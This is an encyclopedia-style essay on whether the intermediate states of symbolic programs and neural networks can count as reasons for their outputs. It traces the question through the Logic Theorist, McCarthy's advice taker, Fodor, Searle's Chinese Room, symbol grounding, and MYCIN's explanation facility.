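# Reasons in symbolic and learned AI: whether a system's intermediate states can be read as justifications

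## Reasons, causes and the two kinds of AI system

An artificial intelligence system passes through many internal states between its input and output. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether these intermediate states can be the system's reasons for the output or only causes of it. The disagreement covers two kinds of system. Symbolic systems apply explicit rules to expressions built from discrete symbols, and they dominated AI research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. Sub-symbolic systems, which have led the field since about 2012, are today mostly trained neural networks and work with patterns of numbers that no designer wrote.

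Suppose a symbolic system and a neural network are both asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The symbolic system can write "Dallas is in Texas" on its way to the answer "Austin", and anyone who knows English can read that step. The neural network also answers "Austin", after computing many thousands of numbers with no sentence among them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern for Texas among the numbers inside one such network. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Both systems therefore have an intermediate state that looks like a step of reasoning. The remaining question is what would make either step a reason for the answer, as well as a stage in the mechanism that produced it.

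### How the two kinds of system work

A symbol here is a discrete mark that a program can store, copy and compare with other marks, such as the string "Texas". Symbols combine into expressions much as words combine into sentences, and an expression can state a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. A rule specifies what the program writes when it finds expressions of a given form. Under modus ponens, for instance, a program that has stored "P" and "if P then Q" writes "Q", whether P concerns geography or bacteria. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat this independence from subject matter as the hallmark of symbolic programs. A learned association, by contrast, links one particular input to one particular output.

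A neural network consists of units, often called neurons, which its designers arrange in layers. Every connection between units has a number, its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function f. For a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, this comes to

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and a is the unit's activation, the number it passes to the next layer. Take inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −3, and a function that turns any negative sum into zero. The sum is −2, so the activation is 0. Nothing in this arithmetic mentions Dallas. If a network represents Dallas at all, it usually does so through a pattern spread over many units, each of which takes part in many other patterns too. Researchers call this a distributed representation.

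An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It measures how far the network's output falls from a target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. A language model is a network whose target is the next word, or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. Once trained, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, appends a likely one, and takes the lengthened text as its next input. Developers then usually train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies.

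### Justifying reasons, motivating reasons and mere causes

Suppose it is Sunday, the village shop closes on Sundays, and Anna believes the shop is shut. The fact that it is Sunday is a justifying reason for her belief, because it supports the belief whether or not she has thought about what day it is. But Anna has lost track of the week and believes the shop is shut because she thinks today is a public holiday. The holiday is her motivating reason, the consideration on which she bases her belief, and it is a bad one because there is no holiday. Her brother also believes the shop is shut, but only because he is tired and does not want to walk there. His tiredness is a mere cause. A psychologist could cite it to explain his belief, but it has no bearing on whether the shop is shut, and her brother would be unlikely to offer it if asked how he knew.

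The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws similar distinctions for actions, calling justifying reasons "normative". It also distinguishes the role of an agent's internal state from the role of what that state is about, a distinction that matters for machines. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. As he deliberates, he weighs her supposed infidelity, which concerns Desdemona, but the killing is explained by a fact about Othello, namely that he has this belief.

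Most philosophers of action take justifying reasons to be facts, because only what is the case can count in favour of anything. If the weather will be bad on Sunday, good weather is not a reason for anyone to visit the Isle of Wight that day. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, are more divided. Turri, in *The Ontology of Epistemic Reasons*, argues that reasons for belief are mental states. One argument for this view, which Sylvan takes from John Pollock in *Epistemic Reasons I*, is that a fact seems to justify nothing by itself. If Anna is unaware that it is Sunday, that fact does not seem to justify any of her beliefs. Sylvan answers that a person needs the right mental state to possess a reason, but that this does not make the state the reason. An argument for taking reasons to be facts or propositions is that evidence has to rule out hypotheses by being inconsistent with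 them, and propositions are the kind of thing that can be inconsistent with one another.

If justifying reasons are facts, no state inside a computer is one. The fact that Dallas is in Texas, for example, is about a city and held before anyone built the machine. Reading an intermediate state as a reason then means reading it as the system's taking that fact to support the conclusion. "Taking" is a technical term here and need not involve conscious thought. On Sylvan's modest version, to treat a consideration like a reason is to be disposed to think in the ways that would be appropriate if it were one, and a thinker can do that without having the concept of a reason. If Turri is right, an intermediate state could itself be a reason, but only if it was a mental state, which is a demanding condition for a machine. The choice between these views matters less for examining AI systems than one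 might expect, because either way somebody has to establish what the state is about and how that bears on the answer.

### Interpreting, explaining and justifying

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank turns down her mortgage application because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what the number means, and the bank tells her that it represents her creditworthiness, which is very poor. When she asks where it came from, the bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 weighted connections, and the list of some 100,000 numbers that encodes her finances and social media activity. She can watch the network calculate her score. But when she points to a unit in the middle with an output of 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her, the bank replies that it means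 nothing by itself. The bank also cannot tell her whether her score is low because of her income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

Lucie has an interpretation of the output, since she knows what 550 means. She also has a complete causal explanation. But she lacks a justification, some consideration that counts in favour of regarding her as a bad risk. Computer scientists have made a similar distinction. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition on which an explanation answers how the system arrived at a prediction, and a justification answers why we should believe that the prediction is correct. Research on the insides of networks is mainly concerned with explanation. Its best-known branch is mechanistic interpretability, to which the Texas finding belongs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic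 Interpretability* (2025) defines that field by its pursuit of falsifiable, causal-mechanistic explanations.

A decision can also be justified without being explained. A clerk could read Lucie's file and write a sound case for refusing the loan, and that case could have nothing to do with what SmartCredit computed. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, warns that relying heavily on justifications can end in persuasion.

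Cappelen and Dever think that interpretation has to come before justification. "Without content, there are no reasons", they write, and by content they mean what a state represents. Unless the output 550 means something about Lucie, there is no claim to justify, and unless something else has content, there is nothing to justify it with. They also argue that people have long justified their decisions to one another while knowing nothing about the neural networks in their own heads, so knowledge of a system's inner computation cannot be necessary for giving reasons. It doesn't follow that such knowledge is irrelevant, though Cappelen and Dever find that conclusion tempting. Anna's brother could tell a neighbour that the shop is shut because it is Sunday, which would be an excellent justification but a false account of why he believes it. With a machine, examining the mechanism may be the only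 way to discover such a mismatch.

### Five conditions on a reason

The literature suggests five conditions that an intermediate state might have to meet before it counts as a reason for a conclusion:

1. The state has a meaning.
2. It plays a causal role in producing the conclusion.
3. Its content supports the conclusion.
4. The conclusion rests on the state because of that support.
5. Someone can ask the system for the reason, and the system can revise it under challenge.

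According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation largely agree that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information, so correlation alone is not enough. A representation must also be capable of error. Flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but occasionally a bee does. If the state meant whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Many philosophers therefore hold that a state means what it has the function of detecting, and that it has this function because evolution, or training in the case of a network, selected it for that.

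A state can also carry information that the system doesn't use. A researcher might be able to tell from a network's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, even though the network doesn't use that information to choose the verb. The researcher can test this by erasing the information about number and checking whether the network starts choosing the wrong verb forms.

Even a meaningful state that affects the output may not support it. If the state that led to "Austin" had meant that Dallas has a large airport, it would have worked by association and given nobody grounds for the answer. A state that meant "Dallas is in Oklahoma" and led to "Oklahoma City" would be like Anna's belief about the holiday. Its content would support the answer if true, but it is false, so the state could at most be a motivating reason.

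The requirement that the conclusion rest on the state concerns what philosophers call basing, the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone actually holds it. A badly written program might print "Austin" whenever the last line in its memory is eighteen characters long, as "Dallas is in Texas" is. That line has a meaning, it causes the output and its content supports the output, but the program printed "Austin" only because of the line's length. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give a human parallel. If one person donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying and another donates because most doctors have brown eyes, only the first gets things right, though the charity receives the money in both cases.

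*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing, because models succeed at tasks while giving faulty explanations and correctly diagnose problems that they then fail to fix. This evidence does not establish the conclusion. A faulty explanation suggests that the success did not rest on that explanation, but it may have rested on an internal state that the explanation left out.

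The idea that a reason must be open to question comes from a tradition that treats justification as a social practice. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on Robert Brandom's version, in which a speaker's commitments and entitlements depend on speakers assessing one another. A line in a program's memory that nobody could query or dispute would not count as a justification in such a practice. Knoks and Slavkovik raise a more practical complaint, that the only justification available for a decision by an agent trained by reward is that the decision maximised the reward, which is uninformative to the person asking.

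Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions a reason needs. Paul Boghossian's view is among the stricter ones because it requires a reasoner to take the premises to justify the conclusion. Such accounts often presuppose beliefs, and Millière and Buckner point out that language models fail them at once if they have no beliefs. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require less. As *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) presents their position, a rule built into a thinker's architecture can largely fill the role of this taking, even if the thinker has no explicit attitude towards the rule. They do require sentence-like states and a logical rule. Symbolic programs fit these requirements, but it is doubtful whether neural networks do. Buckner has defended a still lower threshold, on which judgements of similarity based on something like a mental map can count as inference.

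Verdicts on current language models differ just as widely. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) denies that these models evaluate reasons as reasons. On this view, a model that generates several candidate explanations and keeps the most frequent one has only made a statistical selection. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses a less demanding standard, which it calls weak reasons-responsiveness. An agent meets it if it has a mechanism that, in at least some alternative situation, would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it. The paper suggests that, by this standard, current models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. Part of this dispute is about how demanding the standard should be. But the sceptical argument also comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude from the fact that a model was trained to predict text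 that predicting text is all it does. Many different computations could underlie a statistical procedure for choosing among outputs, and only experiments on the trained network can show which of them it carries out.

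## Why classical AI treated symbolic states as reasons

The first AI programs proved theorems, and a proof is a list of reasons. Each line is either an assumption or a consequence of earlier lines, so a reader who accepts the assumptions and checks the steps has grounds for accepting the last line. When a computer's memory held those same lines, it was natural to regard them as the program's reasons too. Between the mid-1950s and the mid-1970s, researchers extended this interpretation from logic to everyday planning, chess and language, where it is harder to defend.

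### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described one of the earliest of these programs in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). The Logic Theorist, as people usually call it, searched for proofs in elementary logic. Its makers wanted to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems at all. They took their problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derive the laws of logic from a handful of axioms. One of the program's shorter proofs shows that if p implies not-p, then not-p:

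1. (p or p) implies p. This is an axiom.
2. (not-p or not-p) implies not-p. This is line 1 with "not-p" in place of "p".
3. (p implies not-p) implies not-p. This is line 2 rewritten, because *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q".

Anyone can check this proof in a few seconds, but finding it is harder because the axiom doesn't show which substitution to try. A program could list every consequence of the axioms until it reached the theorem, but Newell, Shaw and Simon saw that this would take impossibly long for all but the simplest theorems.

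The Logic Theorist worked backwards instead. To prove a theorem B, it searched its stored theorems for one of the form "A implies B". When it found one, it added A to a list of subproblems. To prove "A implies C", it could look for "A implies B" and then take "B implies C" as the subproblem. It also compared the structure of each stored theorem with that of its target and skipped those that differed too much. Rules of thumb like this, which AI researchers call heuristics, usually shorten a search, but they can make a program skip a useful theorem.

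Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program 52 theorems from the second chapter of *Principia*, and it proved 38 of them. It found about half of these proofs in less than a minute each.

### The Dallas question as a derivation

A symbolic program can answer the question about Dallas with the same two operations, matching and substitution. Suppose its memory holds two facts and a rule:

- Fact 1: in(Dallas, Texas)
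- Fact 2: capital(Austin, Texas)
- Rule: in(x, y), capital(z, y) → state-capital(z, x)

In English, the rule states that if x is in y, and z is the capital of y, then z is the capital of the state that contains x. The letters x, y and z are variables. Any name can take the place of a variable, provided that it does so everywhere the same letter occurs. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the rule's first condition, in(x, y), with Fact 1. Both consist of "in" and two places, so they match if x is Dallas and y is Texas.
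2. It puts these names into the rest of the rule and obtains a new expression, capital(z, Texas) → state-capital(z, Dallas).
3. It compares capital(z, Texas) with Fact 2. "Capital" and "Texas" are the same in both, so they match if z is Austin.
4. It writes a second new expression, state-capital(Austin, Dallas), and prints the first name in it.

The program only has to check whether two strings are the same, which requires no knowledge of Texas. If Fact 2 had been capital(Sacramento, California), step 3 would have failed at "California" and the program would have printed nothing.

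The expression from step 2 is a good candidate for a reason. In English, it means that whatever city is the capital of Texas is the capital of the state containing Dallas. It causes the next step and, combined with Fact 2, supports the answer. An engineer can confirm that the program uses Fact 1 by changing it to in(Dallas, California). If the program also has Sacramento stored as the capital of California, the answer becomes "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues got the same change of answer from a neural network, but they first had to find the pattern for Texas, whereas here the programmer typed in "Texas". All of this assumes that the string "Texas" means the state of Texas.

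### McCarthy's route to the airport

The Logic Theorist stored logical formulas as expressions, but its heuristics were part of the program code. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed writing the heuristics as sentences too. He presented the idea in December 1958, before he had started to program it. People would be able to improve the behaviour of the proposed program, the "advice taker", by telling it things, without knowing how it worked inside. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

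In his example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to go to the airport. The premises include at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home) and want(at(I, airport)). Another premise is the rule that if people can walk around in x, y and z are both in x, and the man is at y, then he can walk from y to z.

The program can deduce that the man can walk from the desk to the car by substituting "home" for x, "desk" for y and "car" for z. A similar rule, with "county" for x, lets it deduce that he can drive from home to the airport once he is at the car. Further premises join the two actions into a plan, and the last of the sixteen premises turns a plan for getting something wanted into an instruction to take its first step. After eight deductions the program derives do(go(desk, car, walking)), which starts the action. The premises look like the man's reasons for walking to his car, and the program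 uses a single rule of inference that combines substitution with modus ponens, much as in the Dallas derivation.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who spoke in the discussion at Teddington, did not believe that anyone could reach this conclusion by sound deduction. He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper, that the man might do better to cancel his flight, and that the example ignored what time it was. He also objected to the program's premise that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. The man is "at" his desk only in the sense of being near it, and if nearness worked this way, everything would be near everything else.

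McCarthy replied that he had meant "at" only as a convenient label for the relation between a place and a smaller place within it. He added that the logic was supposed to be faultless, but nobody could guarantee the premises. Each expression still supports the next, but a valid derivation justifies its conclusion only if its premises are acceptable. Starting on any plan that leads to something one wants is a poor policy when better plans are available. By the standards of the previous section, McCarthy's premises could be a program's motivating reasons without justifying what it did, like Anna's belief that today is a public holiday.

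### Symbols that designate

By the mid-1970s, writing programs in this style had produced a general theory. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns, called symbols, which combine into expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. They hypothesised that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that any large enough symbol system could be organised to be intelligent (sufficiency), and that any intelligent system, including a person, would prove on analysis to be a symbol system (necessity).

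Newell and Simon's claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence matters more for the question of reasons than their claim that such systems are sufficient. If human thought consists of operations on expressions, then a person's reasons are expressions too, and a program with the right expressions has reasons just as a person does. Newell and Simon presented necessity as an empirical hypothesis that could turn out to be false. Their evidence came partly from programs and partly from psychology, where researchers had recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems and had written symbolic programs to model what they did. The success of neural networks since 2012 counts against necessity, unless these networks also contain symbol systems.

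Newell and Simon also needed to explain how a symbol stands for something. By their account, formal logic had made progress by treating proofs as a game with meaningless tokens, and the first theories of computation had treated data as mere strings of zeros and ones. They thought meaning returned in 1956 with list processing, a programming technique in which an item in memory can hold the address of another item. They said that an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, the string "Texas" designates the Dallas program's stored facts about Texas when it leads the program to them.

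Philosophers mean more than this when they say that "Texas" refers to Texas. An editor's note to the lecture's reprint in *Mind Design II* points out that Newell and Simon's terms concern only relationships within a computer. The note may be slightly unfair, because Newell and Simon said that a symbol system exists in a world of objects wider than its own expressions, and their definition doesn't exclude cities or states. But the Dallas program would fit this wider reading poorly, because its behaviour depends on Texas only through whoever types in the facts. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, the program would keep printing "Austin" until somebody edited Fact 2.

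### How a reason can also be a cause

The philosopher John Haugeland coined the name "good old-fashioned AI" for this research programme in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). He took it to rest on the claims that we deal with things intelligently because we can think about them reasonably, and that this capacity amounts to automatic symbol manipulation inside us. He also described a difficulty for the second claim. If the meanings of the symbols affect how they are manipulated, the process seems not to be mechanical, since meanings exert no physical force, but if the meanings have no effect, it seems not to be reasoning.

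His solution was that a machine can act in keeping with what its symbols mean by following rules about their form. A child who adds 27 and 15 on paper writes 2 under the 7 and the 5, carries 1, and writes 4. The child can do this by rote, using rules that mention only numerals and columns. Whoever devised the rules made sure they give correct sums, so anyone who follows them gets the right answer without having to think about quantities.

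Jerry Fodor, who did more than any other philosopher to defend the view that thinking is computation, drew a more ambitious conclusion. Suppose a woman believes that it is Sunday and that the shop closes on Sundays, and this leads her to believe that the shop is shut. The first two beliefs cause the third, presumably through events in her brain. They also support it. But causes in the brain work through physical properties, such as electric charge, while support depends on meaning, and it is puzzling that the two should ever coincide. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) and elsewhere, Fodor argued that computers show how they can. His argument has three premises:

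1. **Valid rules apply by shape alone.** To use modus ponens on "P" and "if P then Q", it is enough to recognise that the first expression recurs in the second after the word "if".
2. **Such rules preserve truth under an interpretation.** An interpretation assigns an object to each name and a relation to each word such as "in". Any interpretation that makes the two facts and the rule of the Dallas program true also makes state-capital(Austin, Dallas) true.
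3. **A machine's physical transitions can follow shape.** Inside a computer an expression is a pattern of voltages. Engineers can build a circuit in which the patterns for "P" and for "if P then Q" together produce the pattern for "Q".

A single symbolic state can both cause the next state and support it. The state has its effects because of its form, and the rules guarantee that transitions between forms match relations between meanings.

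This answers philosophers who had held that a reason cannot be a cause because it bears a logical relation to what it explains. Donald Davidson had argued against them in 1963. He pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason, and that the natural way to describe such a case is to say that the reason did not cause the action. Davidson did not supply a mechanism by which reasons could cause actions, but Fodor did. The mechanism requires expressions with parts that a rule can match, which is why Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later used the same picture to argue against neural networks.

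The argument shows that cause and support can go together, but not that they do in any particular program. The badly written program of the previous section, which printed "Austin" because a line was eighteen characters long, also ran on physical transitions that followed shape. Even in a well-designed program, the meaning of an expression has no effect on what the program does. If everyone agreed tomorrow to use the word "Texas" for California, the program would run exactly as before. Fodor accepted this and held that computation has access only to form. This raises a question about basing, namely whether a conclusion can rest on a reason's support when only the reason's shape has any effect. Lewis Carroll's puzzle about rules and premises makes the question harder.

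### States that are premises of nothing

Fodor's argument best suits a program that works forward from premises to a conclusion. The Logic Theorist worked backward. When its goal was to prove B and it found "A implies B", that goal caused it to add A to its list of subproblems. In the finished proof, A supports B, so causation during the search ran in the opposite direction from support. The A on the list was also something the program still had to prove, not a claim that A is true. The program could record B as proved only after matching A with an axiom or a known theorem. At that point, establishing A caused the program to record B, so causation and support ran in the same direction.

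A search that ends with a three-line proof can leave many subproblems that led nowhere. These help explain why the search took as long as it did, but none of them is a reason for the theorem. Failing to find a proof is not evidence against a theorem either, since the 14 theorems that the Logic Theorist failed to prove follow from the axioms, as do the 38 it proved.

This affects a central part of Newell and Simon's theory, because their second general hypothesis is about search. They held that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. In chess the test is easy to state, because a program can recognise checkmate. But no program could generate only winning moves, so chess programs generated many moves and scored them with measures that Newell and Simon called "approximate,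 and often erroneous".

One can read such a score as a proposition. A score of +3 might mean that the move will probably lead to a win, and would then count in favour of playing it. But this differs from the support that Fodor's second premise describes. The rule "play the move with the highest score" applies by shape, as modus ponens does, but it doesn't preserve truth, and a program can follow it perfectly and lose. Whether the scores are good reasons depends on how well they predict the results of games, which nobody can establish by inspecting the rule.

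Other states do not bear on the conclusion. A program might count the subproblems it has tried, so that it can stop after a thousand, or keep an agenda that determines which one comes next. A counter that reads 999 means that the program has tried 999 subproblems, and it can affect the output by ending the search. It may even be a reason to stop. But it has no bearing on whether a theorem follows from the axioms, or on which city is the capital of Texas. Symbolic programs have many states like these, so a state can be symbolic without being a premise.

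McCarthy hoped to turn as much of this machinery as possible into sentences, but he acknowledged that many of his heuristics would have the form of a stimulus and a response. He conjectured that the line between unconscious and conscious thought in people separates heuristics that we merely obey from those that serve as premises. He also thought the program's intelligence, if it had any, would lie in the choice of premises rather than in the deductions. Bar-Hillel regarded that choice as the decisive problem. He asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the relevant ones, and he thought a program that could do this for any problem would be vastly harder to write than one that proved theorems in elementary logic.

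Their exchange shows a limit on what a reader can learn from a derivation. Suppose the advice taker had stored the fact that the road to the airport was closed, but its search had not retrieved it. The derivation would be valid and easy to follow, and it would list every premise the program had used, but it would not show that a relevant fact was missing, or why. Later programs that recorded their derivations and printed them as explanations had the same weakness.

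### The labels that programmers choose

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the paper concentrated on three mistakes that AI specialists made. One was the use of "wishful mnemonics", labels that credit part of a program with an ability it may not have. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott complains about researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He writes that until such a researcher is "proven innocent", the label merely begs the question. He recommends calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher can still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding.

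It is easy to try this on the Dallas program. With arbitrary labels, its memory contains:

- G1(G4, G5)
- G2(G6, G5)
- G1(x, y), G2(z, y) → G3(z, x)

The program performs the same four steps as before and writes G3(G6, G4). But a reader can no longer tell that it has been working on geography. The expressions could just as well describe a family in which Ben is a child of Carol and Diane is Carol's sister. If G1 means "is a child of", G2 means "is a sister of" and G3 means "is an aunt of", the program has correctly deduced that Diane is Ben's aunt.

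The derivation remains valid after the renaming, because the conclusion is true on any interpretation that makes the facts and the rule true. But it has lost its subject matter, which the labels supplied. In terms of the five conditions, shape alone links the premises to the conclusion, but it does not give the program's states any particular meaning.

The usual reply to McDermott is that an expression gets its meaning from its role in the whole program, and two facts and one rule are too few to give it much of a role. If the populations of Texan cities, the rivers that cross the state and the dates of its governors are added, the family interpretation soon makes most of the stored expressions false. Haugeland compared interpreting a formal system to deciphering a coded message. A short message may have several solutions, but a long one is very unlikely to make sense in two different ways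 by accident.

Hilary Putnam showed in the early 1980s that deliberate reinterpretation is always possible, however many facts one adds. For example, we can interpret "Texas" as California and "California" as Texas. We then interpret "in" as the relation that a city has to California if it is located in Texas, to Texas if it is located in California, and to any other state if it is located in that state. On this interpretation, in(Dallas, Texas) is still true. If we adjust "capital" and every other relation in the same way, every stored sentence that was true remains true. Some philosophers argue that this interpretation can be ruled out because nobody would use a word for so contrived a relation, but their argument relies on something besides the program's expressions and the rules that connect them.

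McDermott's warning applies beyond symbolic AI. Envisioning's glossary entry *wishful mnemonics* (2026) reports that Mitchell's writing has revived the phrase to describe how researchers talk about the reasoning of language models.

### The Chinese Room and symbol grounding

John Searle argued in 1980 that no program could give its symbols a meaning of their own. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with rule books. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing. The man looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back other characters, as the books direct. The rules are so good that the Chinese speakers outside believe they are having a conversation, but the man understands none of it. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not sufficient for understanding.

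The main reply to Searle is that the whole system of man, books and paper understands Chinese, and the man is only one component, comparable to a computer's processor. Searle answered that the man could memorise the books and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply respond that his head would then hold two systems, and that when he says in English that he doesn't understand Chinese, he speaks for only one of them. The disagreement has lasted because Searle infers from the man's lack of understanding that the system doesn't understand either, and his opponents reject that inference but can't show that the system does understand.

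Even if Searle is right, the Dallas derivation can justify the answer "Austin" to anyone who reads it as intended, just as a printed proof can justify a theorem to a mathematician even though paper has no understanding. A machine proof too long for anyone to read can also justify a theorem if there is a trustworthy way to check it. Searle's argument bears on the stronger claim that the derivation contains the program's own reasons. If the expressions mean something only because people interpret them, the program can store and produce justifications without having reasons of its own.

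In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated the difficulty as the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone can look up an unknown string of characters and find only more unknown strings. Harnad argued that a symbolic program is in the same position, because its symbols lead to other symbols and connect to the world only through the people who interpret them. In his view, some symbols need a direct connection to the things they stand for, through an ability to detect those things and act on them. Other symbols can then be defined using the grounded ones. For instance, a robot that could recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from a description.

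Nils Nilsson, who had worked on symbolic robots since the 1960s, replied in 2007 that the charge misrepresents the physical symbol system hypothesis. Newell and Simon had defined designation as a system's ability to affect an object or to behave in ways that depend on it, and a robot with cameras and motors can do this with objects around it. Nilsson defends the hypothesis well, but he accepts Harnad's demand for a connection to the world, and his defence does not cover a program without sensors, such as the one that answers the question about Dallas.

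A more promising reply for such a program starts from how people use names. Someone who has never been to Texas can still talk about it. Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that such a person's use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who had contact with the place. The string in the program's memory has a similar history, since whoever typed it in was talking about Texas. But Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and the Dallas program has no intentions. Its expressions can therefore get their meaning from the typist only if the history is enough without that intention.

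Grounding is much less of a problem in the fields where classical AI began. A chess program's symbols stand for pieces in a game that the program can inspect and change, and the Logic Theorist kept the formulas it was working on in its own memory. A state in either program can meet Newell and Simon's definition of designation without a camera or a person typing in information, but a state in a program that answers questions about Dallas cannot.

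## How expert systems explained themselves, and what they could not justify

In the 1970s AI researchers began to build expert systems, symbolic programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying rules collected from specialists. Several advised doctors, who were unlikely to act on a recommendation without knowing the grounds for it, so the designers added commands that let users ask for the program's reasons. If a program's expressions were its reasons, as classical AI assumed, it only had to store its derivation and print the relevant part. The printed answers accurately described what the program had done, but they often did not explain why the rules were right, which was what a doctor or a student most wanted to know.

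### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and others developed at Stanford University, helped doctors to identify the bacteria behind an infection and to choose antibiotics. According to *Details of the Consultation System*, the original version had 200 rules. Rule 37 has four conditions:

1. The organism is Gram-negative, which is the result of a standard staining test.
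2. It is rod-shaped.
3. It is facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen.
4. The patient did not catch the infection in hospital.

If all four conditions hold, MYCIN concludes with a certainty factor of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The specialists used the certainty factor to express how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

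In forward chaining, as *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes it, a program starts from known data and applies whatever rules fit. MYCIN mostly chained backward from a goal, as the Logic Theorist had done, and any condition of a rule that it had not yet established became a new goal. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a consultation that went as follows:

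1. To identify an organism, MYCIN tried Rule 3, which needed the organism's category.
2. To find the category, it tried Rule 37, which needed to know where the patient had caught the infection.
3. It had no rule for finding that out, so it asked the doctor.

The doctor typed WHY instead of answering MYCIN's question. MYCIN replied that the information would help determine the organism's category, and printed Rule 37 in English, separating the three conditions it had already established from the fourth. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up one goal, replied that it needed the category to determine the organism's identity, and printed Rule 3. The HOW command moved down instead. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it cited Rule 27. For the Gram stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

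MYCIN took these answers from a record it built during the consultation, which listed each goal, the rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded. The rules were made up of 60 standard components, each with a template for turning it into English, so the same stored expression drove the inference and supplied the explanation. This made MYCIN's explanations faithful to its reasoning, which people's accounts of their own thinking and language models' explanations often are not.

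Clancey reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN interpreted the WHY command only as a request for the rule that mentioned the current goal and the further goal that this rule served. A doctor who has just read Rule 37 may want to know why an infection caught outside hospital points to the Enterobacteriaceae. If she types WHY, she gets Rule 3 instead of an answer. Randall Davis, who wrote this part of the program, had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other kinds of "why" question.

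### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and that April he wrote an essay about one of its rules, which was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. He also wondered whether MYCIN understood the rule, and if not, "how could it be said to be reasoning?"

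The medical reason is that tetracycline collects in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Clancey set it out as a chain:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bones → the teeth become discoloured → an undesirable change to the body → do not give tetracycline

MYCIN had only the two ends of this chain. It still performed well because the steps between them are the same for every young patient, so working through them each time would not change any prescription.

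The omission became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected to be able to apply MYCIN's explanations easily, but *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey 1981), a report that became a journal article in 1983, describes his surprise at how little they helped students. Students have to learn when to break a rule. Suppose a seven-year-old has an infection that may kill her, and tetracycline is the drug most likely to save her. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving it to young children exists to protect their teeth can see that she should have it anyway. MYCIN would apply the rule unless somebody had written an exception.

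Clancey's other example is an outbreak of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*. People normally caught it by visiting the San Joaquin Valley in California, but in the 1970s unusual winds carried the fungus to people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not been there. An expert who knew how the disease reaches a patient could work this out, but MYCIN's rules did not describe that process.

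### What else a rule leaves out

Clancey called the knowledge that justifies a rule its support. For instance, Rule 543 makes MYCIN treat *E. coli* as a possible cause in some cases of bacterial meningitis if the patient is taking steroids. The support for this rule is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. He distinguished support from strategy, the plan for what to investigate first, and from structure, the classifications that a strategy relies on, such as the division of causes into common and unusual.

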